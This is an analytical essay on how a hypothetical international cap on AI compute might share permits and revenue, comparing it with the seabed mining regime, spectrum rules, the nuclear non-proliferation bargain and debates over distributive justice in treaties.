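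The Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries took it to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued interim orders in the cases, the first of their kind it had heard, without deciding who was right. The Authority's council again put off rules for commercial mining that month, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining for now, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

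Meanwhile, a second company passed an early stage of the American process in June (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). By October, the areas claimed under American law were about as large as those under the Authority's licences (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). Conservation groups have sued over the approval of an early step in The Metals Company's application. The company expected a final decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, 2026, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*).

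The Authority can't stop an American company from lifting nodules, but it can make them harder to sell. The convention forbids its members to recognise rights to minerals taken from the Area outside its rules. A company that needed a foreign smelter or foreign customers could therefore face lawsuits over who owned its cargo.

Some duties may also bind a state that never joined a treaty. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) separates the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals from its rules on pollution. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent harm, take proper care and assess environmental effects beforehand bind the United States as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. The duty to share benefits has much less support outside the convention. If the same holds for AI, a state that rejected a compute treaty might still have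 to take precautions against a catastrophe that would harm its neighbours, but it would not have to give them permits.

A compute cap depends far more on American membership than the seabed regime does. The Authority can still license everyone else's mines if the United States stays out. In the worked case, if the United States ran its 28.8 million H100e outside the cap, the other parties could limit only the remaining 11.2 million. They would have an advantage the Authority lacks, because American datacenters need new chips from Taiwan, whose factories need Dutch machines. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or the Authority, so a treaty modelled on the seabed regime might leave out the place where most AI chips are made.

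### A principle written for weaker states

Permanent sovereignty began as a defence against foreign companies. In the early 1950s American firms owned Chile's largest copper mines, and Iran had just nationalised a British oil company. Chile and other Latin American countries pressed the United Nations to recognise each people's right to control its own resources. Newly independent countries in Asia and Africa supported them, because many had inherited mining and oil concessions granted under colonial rule.

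In December 1962 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1803 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. It declares that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their "natural wealth and resources", which they must use for national development and the well-being of their people. A state may nationalise property for public need or security if it pays "appropriate compensation". The resolution also requires states to honour investment agreements they have freely made, a provision that helped win the votes of countries whose companies owned mines abroad.

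Permanent sovereignty once helped Chile resist American mining companies, but applied to datacenters, it would help the United States resist a Chilean claim to some of the world's compute. The principle would still serve its original purpose in a country that hosts foreign datacenters, such as Malaysia, whose government might want some of Microsoft's local capacity for its own hospitals.

Resolution 1803 covers natural resources, though, and chips such as the H100 are not natural resources. In 1974, developing countries won a vote for a broader text, the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. It extends a state's permanent sovereignty to "all its wealth, natural resources and economic activities", which would include datacenters. The United States was one of only six countries to vote against the charter, partly because it weakened the protection of foreign investors, so an American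 negotiator who relied on it now would be citing a text that their own government rejected.

The United States doesn't need either text to control datacenters within its borders, because ordinary territorial jurisdiction already lets a government regulate the buildings, machines and companies there. Congress can decide who runs a datacenter in Virginia, and no other state may send inspectors there without American consent.

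The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, set a limit on that power. The United States won damages from Canada because fumes from a Canadian smelter had harmed farms in Washington State, and the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. If the same reasoning covered AI, the United States would have to take precautions against AI in Virginia causing serious harm abroad. The case is not a precedent for sharing compute, however, because it gave American farmers no share of the smelter's output.

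States can also give up some of their control by treaty. In 2014 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against China's export limits on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. The panel accepted that China had sovereignty over its minerals, but held that it had to exercise that sovereignty within the trade rules it had agreed to. Similarly, territorial jurisdiction lets the United States refuse a compute cap or demand major concessions for joining, but it would not excuse breaking a cap the country had ratified.

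### Common heritage for the limit, with private chips

Treating chips as common heritage would require states to take machines that companies had lawfully bought and place them under an international body. The principle has never been applied that way, even at sea. Pardo feared that coastal states would extend their claims until little was left for everyone else, and the Law of the Sea Convention did give them control of the seabed to at least 200 nautical miles. Datacenters are already inside national borders, so a common heritage limited to compute beyond national jurisdiction would contain almost nothing.

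Pardo did not think the world's resources were fixed, however, and observed that technology constantly creates new ones. The safe capacity for AI might be such a resource, whether or not it is morally a commons. The seabed regime leaves mining ships with their owners and lets them sell the minerals they have recovered under the Authority's rules. A compute treaty could copy that structure:

| Seabed regime | Compute treaty |
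|---|---|
| The Area, which nobody may own | The safe capacity, which nobody may own |
| Minerals recovered under a contract, which a company may sell | Permits for a fixed period, which a state or company may sell |
| Mining ships, which stay private | Chips and datacenters, which stay private |

Such a treaty would rule out permanent quotas. A company could own a five-year permit, but the capacity would return to the common pool when the permit expired. This would avoid the problem Iceland had with fishing quotas, when temporary rights became something close to property.

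The sharing rule would need changing because permits for the same period are identical, while mining sites can differ in value. If each application were split in half, every applicant would give up half its permits. In the worked case, current holders would put 20 million H100e into a reserve and the United States would keep 14.4 million. Reserved permits also might not stay with the countries they were meant for. The seabed sites that Nauru and Tonga sponsor came from the pool for developing countries, but the parent company is Canadian. Malawi could similarly lease its permits to Microsoft, which would be a reasonable deal if Malawi received the full scarcity rent.

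The requirement of peaceful use would be a bigger obstacle. Pardo pointed out that the same technology often serves both civilian and military purposes, and that sometimes the only difference is how it is used. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a ban on military AI as a condition of a permit, and inspectors would struggle to tell a model used to plan deliveries from one used to plan troop movements.

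A narrower version would apply common heritage status only to the risk limit. The parties would declare that humanity has a common interest in keeping AI activity within safe capacity, and would bargain over permits separately. This resembles the part of the seabed regime that, Mathlouthi argues, binds even states outside the regime. The United States could accept this version more easily, but it would give Kenya no permits or money, only grounds to object when someone exceeded the limit.

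Most published proposals for AI would share its benefits or control its development without making compute common heritage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, but the fund would depend on contributions rather than on any right to the compute.

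In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis go further and propose a multinational consortium, MAGIC, that alone could develop advanced AI and would distribute the benefits fairly among its member states. MAGIC would be like the Enterprise if the 1982 convention had given it a monopoly on mining. But common heritage belongs to people in every country, including those whose governments refuse to join MAGIC.

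### Radio frequencies and satellite orbits

Like chips, radio transmitters are manufactured, privately owned and located in national territory, and states have jointly regulated their use for more than a century. They now do so through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose constitution describes radio frequencies and satellite orbits as "limited natural resources" that states should use efficiently so that all countries have fair access. A frequency also becomes available again as soon as the transmitter stops, as safe capacity does when its use ends.

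The ITU divides access in two ways. For most satellite services, a government files a plan for its operators, and later applicants must avoid interfering with systems filed earlier. Countries without satellites objected that the best positions would be gone before they could afford to launch. States therefore reserved some capacity in advance, and a 1988 plan gave every country at least one position in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

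Filing first is easy, so governments ask for more than they need. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions, intending to lease them to foreign companies, and kept six after other users protested. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. The ITU cancels rights if operators don't begin using them within seven years, and since 2019 it has also required operators of large satellite networks to launch them in stages. A compute treaty that gave permits to the first applicant would need much shorter deadlines, because a chip can become obsolete in less than seven years.

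Reserving an equal share for each country creates a different problem, because people would get very unequal shares. Suppose a compute treaty set aside 50,000 H100e for each of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 9.65 million in total, about 24% of the cap. At $1 per H100e-hour, each country's permits would be worth $438 million a year, which is about $44,000 per person in Tuvalu and 30 cents per person in India.

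In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial states claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory, almost 36,000 kilometres up. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource under permanent sovereignty. They called the parts above the high seas the common heritage of mankind. Other states rejected the claim because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of space, though the pressure may have helped win the reserved positions. The United States would be making a similar argument from location if it claimed most of the world's safe capacity because the datacenters stand on its soil.

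### Sharing the money without sharing the title

| | Common heritage (seabed) | Permanent sovereignty | Spectrum and orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Minerals beyond national jurisdiction | Natural resources within a state | The use of frequencies and orbital positions |
| Title | Nobody owns them; an authority acts for mankind | The people, with the state in control | Nobody owns them; states hold recorded rights of use |
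| Allocation | Contracts, with half of each area reserved | Each state decides | First filing, beside reserved national shares |
| Benefit sharing | Required, though mining has yet to produce any income to share | None owed to other states | Access only; operators keep the profits |
| Enforcement | Contracts, a tribunal and refusal to recognise title | National courts and police | Mostly the shared wish to avoid interference |

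International spectrum rules govern the resource most like compute, but their enforcement is too weak for a compute cap. A broadcaster that ignores the ITU risks having its own signals drowned out, so most states cooperate out of self-interest. A country that secretly ran a million extra H100e would suffer no interference and might gain a military advantage. A compute treaty would therefore need inspectors, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

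The ITU model also lets successful applicants keep the scarcity rent. Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention offers a remedy that leaves sovereignty in place. Some countries control seabed more than 200 nautical miles from their coasts. They alone may mine it, but after the first five years of production at a site they owe payments that start at 1% of the value produced and rise to 7% by the twelfth year. The Authority passes the money on to the convention's members, with particular attention to the poorest. Developing countries are exempt for minerals of which they are net importers.

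Under a similar rule in the worked case, the United States would keep legal control of its datacenters. At the full 7% rate, with compute at $3 an hour, operators there would pay about $53 billion a year. Worldwide payments would total $74 billion, about a fifth of the scarcity rent. That is much less than an equal dividend would give poorer countries, but American negotiators could accept the rule without conceding that anyone else owned the compute.

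A coastal state owes other countries nothing for the minerals in its own waters. In November 2026, the United States sold its first deep-sea mining leases, off American Samoa, days after a court ruled against the process (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

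## Should distributive justice shape a safety treaty at all?

The states that negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention included redistribution in the 1982 text and removed most of it in 1994, but the United States still did not join. Some legal scholars think a treaty against a common danger should leave redistribution out from the start. Posner and Weisbach first took this position on climate change in their 2010 book *Climate Change Justice* and defended it in *International Paretianism* (2013).

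### A treaty that every state would sign

Under Posner and Weisbach's test, a treaty must benefit at least one state and leave none worse off than it is now. Each state judges its own interests and may count its ethical concerns among them. The test is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose own principle is about individuals. Weisbach later called the name a mistake, because a government may agree to things that make its people worse off.

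The test is about what states will accept, not whether a treaty is just. Posner and Weisbach compare it to a limit on tax policy. A government that asked people to report their incomes but never checked would collect little, however fair its rates. They argue that the history of treaties supports this. The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol after concluding that it would gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. Many authoritarian governments signed human rights treaties and then ignored them. Posner and Weisbach also accuse defenders of equal emission rights of being realistic only when it suits them. Those defenders don't propose sharing each country's oil, presumably because no country would agree, but countries are no more likely to accept equal emission rights.

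The test may exclude less for AI than for climate change. In the worked case, equal tradable permits would cost American firms about $237 billion a year at $1 per H100e-hour, or roughly $700 per American. Assuming Americans value preventing a death at $10 million, somewhat less than their regulators do, the treaty would be worth that price if it cut each person's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 14,000. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year. A treaty that removed a tenth of that risk would cut it by about 1 in 10,000 a year, which would leave Americans better off even with equal shares.

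But the American government would have to believe this. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. If both became worried enough, many different divisions would pass the test, and Posner and Weisbach leave open which to choose. They admit that self-interested states might fight over the gains until no room remained for fairness. They suggest that voters may punish a leader for a treaty that makes them worse off, but not for one that benefits them less than another treaty would have.

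### The argument from urgency

Posner and Weisbach support economic justice but think that pursuing it through a climate treaty could prevent the treaty. They claim that excluding redistribution is the best and possibly the only way to get an effective agreement, according to *David Weisbach*, a page from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. If trying to help poor people prevented a treaty, they would lose most, because they suffer most from a changing climate.

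Delaying a compute cap would be harmful too. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 10% a month, a year spent arguing over shares would let it grow from 40 million H100e to 132 million. Extinction would kill everyone, but Malawians, half of whom are under about 18, would lose more years of life on average than Americans. An engineered pandemic would probably do more damage where hospitals are scarce. But people with few doctors and teachers also have a lot to gain from AI, so an unnecessarily tight cap would hurt them more too.

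Leaving fairness out of a treaty would not necessarily make it quicker to negotiate. Rich countries have views about fair shares too. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones. A compute treaty that let countries keep what they already have would satisfy American senators but risk China refusing to join.

Negotiators could instead postpone the question. When states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven countries had claims to parts of Antarctica, some of which overlapped. The parties agreed that nothing anyone did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken a claim. A compute treaty could freeze holdings on the same terms. But Antarctic claimants earned almost nothing while they waited, whereas American owners would collect about $252 billion a year in scarcity rent and have little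 reason to resume talks. Holding the rent in a joint account until the parties agreed on shares would remove that advantage.

### Shares won by threats

If negotiators ignore fairness, bargaining power decides who gets what. In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter. Each wants to play in the evenings without hearing the other. If they can't agree, Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, and that doesn't entitle him to them.

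Under a compute cap, the state that could best tolerate an AI race would be in Matthew's position. Even if the race endangered everyone, that state would probably be the United States, because it is ahead.

As Bernstein (2016) explains, Posner and Weisbach compare climate measures by their total costs and benefits worldwide, then look for incentives that would bring every country in. A country that gains a lot may need to pay one that gains little to join, and *Climate Change Justice* says that very poor, vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh might have to pay the United States. Kelleher, in *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice* (2016), calls this image "dreadful". He objects that the argument measures benefits by what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much they have. An American might pay $700 for a safer world, which is more than the average annual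 income in Malawi, but a Malawian has just as much to lose.

Poor countries may also refuse such terms. *Political Feasibility and a Global Climate Treaty* includes the argument that they would reject any treaty requiring these payments, because it would ignore or worsen their unjust treatment by rich states. Posner and Weisbach reply that if Indians would reject a treaty they thought unfair, that objection is part of India's interests, and there will be no treaty unless it produces enough gains to satisfy India. This reply keeps their test consistent, but it means negotiators can't leave fairness to philosophers and have to find out what each country considers fair.

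Kelleher also separates two questions that *Climate Change Justice* tends to merge: whether a treaty should reduce inequality in general, and who should bear the burdens it creates. A treaty need not reduce inequality, but someone has to bear its burdens, and rich countries may be best able to. *Climate Justice*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that excessive ethical demands could wreck an agreement but argues that the book gives justice too small a role. A compute treaty would place the largest burden on latecomers, since inspectors would prevent Kenya, for example, from building datacenters it is now free to build.

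### Justice as a goal, a limit or a means

People who say that justice belongs in a treaty can mean different things. Negotiators could treat it as a goal and use the cap to make the world more equal. They could treat it as a limit, so that the treaty pursues only safety but doesn't, for example, cut off hospitals' compute or charge the poorest countries for inspections. Or they could treat it as a means and offer other countries whatever it takes to make them join and comply.

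The Netherlands and Malawi would fare very differently under each.

| Role of justice | The Netherlands | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Little, because it is already rich | A large share of the permits or income |
| Limit | Protection for essential services | The same protection, and no costs it can't afford |
| Means | Generous terms, because chip factories need ASML's machines | Little, because the cap could work without it |

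Posner and Weisbach's objections count mainly against justice as a goal. Justice as a limit on how a treaty pursues safety is harder to dismiss, since even an urgent purpose doesn't justify every way of pursuing it. Using justice only as a means is also flawed, because the money goes to whoever can cause trouble. A country could demand more money by starting to build a large datacenter.

Dennis and colleagues find that existing calls to share the benefits of AI already include everything in this debate except the idea of a limit. Some people want sharing to support development or help poorer countries control their own technology, which are goals in themselves. Others see sharing as a means of strengthening international partnerships.

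### What two plans offer other countries

Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree first and bring in everyone else later. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for datacenters on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls the offer a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI.

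Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped AI development without enforcing the halt globally, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They also cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. A country too weak to matter in 2027 might therefore matter a great deal in 2032. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could probably build frontier models within the next few years by pooling their existing and planned computing power, though keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of those 87 now work in America and might not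 go home.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, governments ban training practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, objects that such a deal has no procedure for making decisions. Agreements are usually meant to limit bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to let a rival destroy their compute unless they had first agreed on how to settle disputes, and doubts that democracies other than the United States would get any real say, because China would not want to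 be outvoted.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that even without more structure, open research and the mutual threat to destroy compute would improve on the present, and that the team had tried hard to avoid concentrating power. This is a fair answer for the United States and China, which could each threaten the other's compute, but Malawi could make no such threat. It might still sign, because an average payment of $1,200 a year per adult would exceed most Malawians' incomes. Plan A could therefore pass Posner and Weisbach's test for Malawi while giving Malawians almost no say in how much danger they face.

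The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers members supervised access to chips instead of money. Members could own large clusters and run them under inspection, and would normally get approval to buy more. Non-members could do neither, though they might be able to rent monitored chips in member countries. Members of the executive council would pay the regular budget, so Malawi would owe nothing. But the treaty would not guarantee any country a set number of chips, an income or access to another country's models.

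The draft would also give most members little control. A Kenyan company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Kenya could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them. To leave, Kenya would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If members had credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its AI facilities or, as a last resort, bomb them, whether or not that country had joined. A rule enforced by sabotage and bombing needs a better justification than the consent of two governments, so justice as a limit matters here even to someone who cares only about safety.

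### What governments have asked for

Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI and a voice in governing it. In the Havana Declaration of September 2023, the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries, joined China in rejecting technological monopolies that hold back poorer countries. A month later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their size, strength or social system. It also opposed using unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on building AI capacity in developing countries. China's action plan of July 2025 called for more computing infrastructure and for help for the global South.

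At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that supports wider access to AI resources but relies on voluntary measures. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund would equal less than 1% of one year's scarcity rent in the worked case.

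None of these texts proposes a cap on compute or an equal amount for every person, so we can't tell from them what governments would demand in return for giving up the right to build. But they could make it awkward for China to join a two-country council that decided who could train a model, because China has told other countries that they all have equal rights to develop AI.

### The nuclear bargain

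The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the obvious precedent for an unequal safety treaty. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and all other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which access to advanced chips would be a key reason to join.

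The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, which supports Posner and Weisbach's view that states will accept an unequal agreement if they gain from it. Most members are safer if their neighbours have no bomb. But India never joined, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 supplier countries exempted India from their restrictions on nuclear trade, which gave it much of what members had received for renouncing weapons.

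Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting stricter inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil also had enrichment technology it wanted to keep secret, so its complaint about unfairness may have been partly an excuse. Still, resentment seems to have had more effect on how much inspection members would accept than on whether they joined. Similar resistance to inspection would be a serious problem for a compute treaty, which needs continuous monitoring of how people use their chips.

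### Do people reject unfair treaties?

Laboratory evidence casts some doubt on Posner and Weisbach's suggestion that people will accept a smaller gain than they could have had. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. The second player rejects offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time, even though accepting would leave them better off. Governments have far more at stake than these players, and few would choose a catastrophe to punish a bad offer. But they might refuse a bad offer if they expected a better one to follow.

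Surveys on climate treaties suggest that many people in rich countries would accept redistribution. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch (2025) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries, and another 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. In the second group, 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported a worldwide carbon dividend. To check whether people were just giving the answer that sounded good, the researchers asked some of them how many policies on a list they supported, without asking which, and found no sign of exaggerated support. However, nobody had to pay anything, and an organised campaign against a real treaty could change many minds.

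In other experiments, people interpreted fairness to suit themselves. Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues (2013) asked Americans and Chinese how countries should divide the cost of cutting emissions. Americans preferred a rule based on current emissions and liked equal rights per person least. Chinese respondents preferred one based on historical emissions and liked current emissions least. Both groups favoured the rule that would cost their own country least. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of imaginary climate treaties. Treaties received more support when they cost households less and when more countries took part.

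Given these results, it is unlikely that any formula would seem fair to everyone. They also suggest that bringing in more countries can increase domestic support for a treaty, so an offer that persuaded Kenya and India to join might also help win support from American voters.

### More holders, more places where control can fail

Safety gives negotiators a separate reason to resist equal shares of chips. Suppose that each government with a large stock has a 1% chance each year of losing control of it through theft, a coup or a decision to cheat. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

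1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

With two holders (n = 2), the chance is 2%. With 60, about the number of countries that would get at least 100,000 H100e under equal division, it is 45%. The comparison exaggerates the difference in risk, because losing control of 100,000 chips is less dangerous than losing control of 20 million. But it explains why Scher and colleagues want large clusters in a manageable number of inspected sites, and advanced chip-making in a small group of countries.

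Concentrating chips in a few countries has dangers too. If two governments control nearly all the chips and both decide to abandon the cap, nobody else can stop them. Scher and colleagues mention placing key equipment in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Keeping some American chips in Switzerland and some Chinese chips in Singapore might therefore make the treaty safer, provided the hosts were reliable.

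The objection also applies only to control over chips. A treaty could give permits for large clusters to operators that pass inspection, divide the permit revenue by population, and distribute votes by a third rule. Sharing the revenue this way would not create more datacenters to guard.

Voting rules could also differ by decision. Raising the cap exposes everyone to more risk, so it makes sense to require broad agreement among states, including those with few chips. Emergency cuts, however, have to be quick. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body tighten some limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve them.

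A vote gives a country little power if the strongest members ignore it. If the United States and China raised the cap against the wishes of most other countries, Kenya could do almost nothing, but the Netherlands could stop shipping the machines that make new chips.
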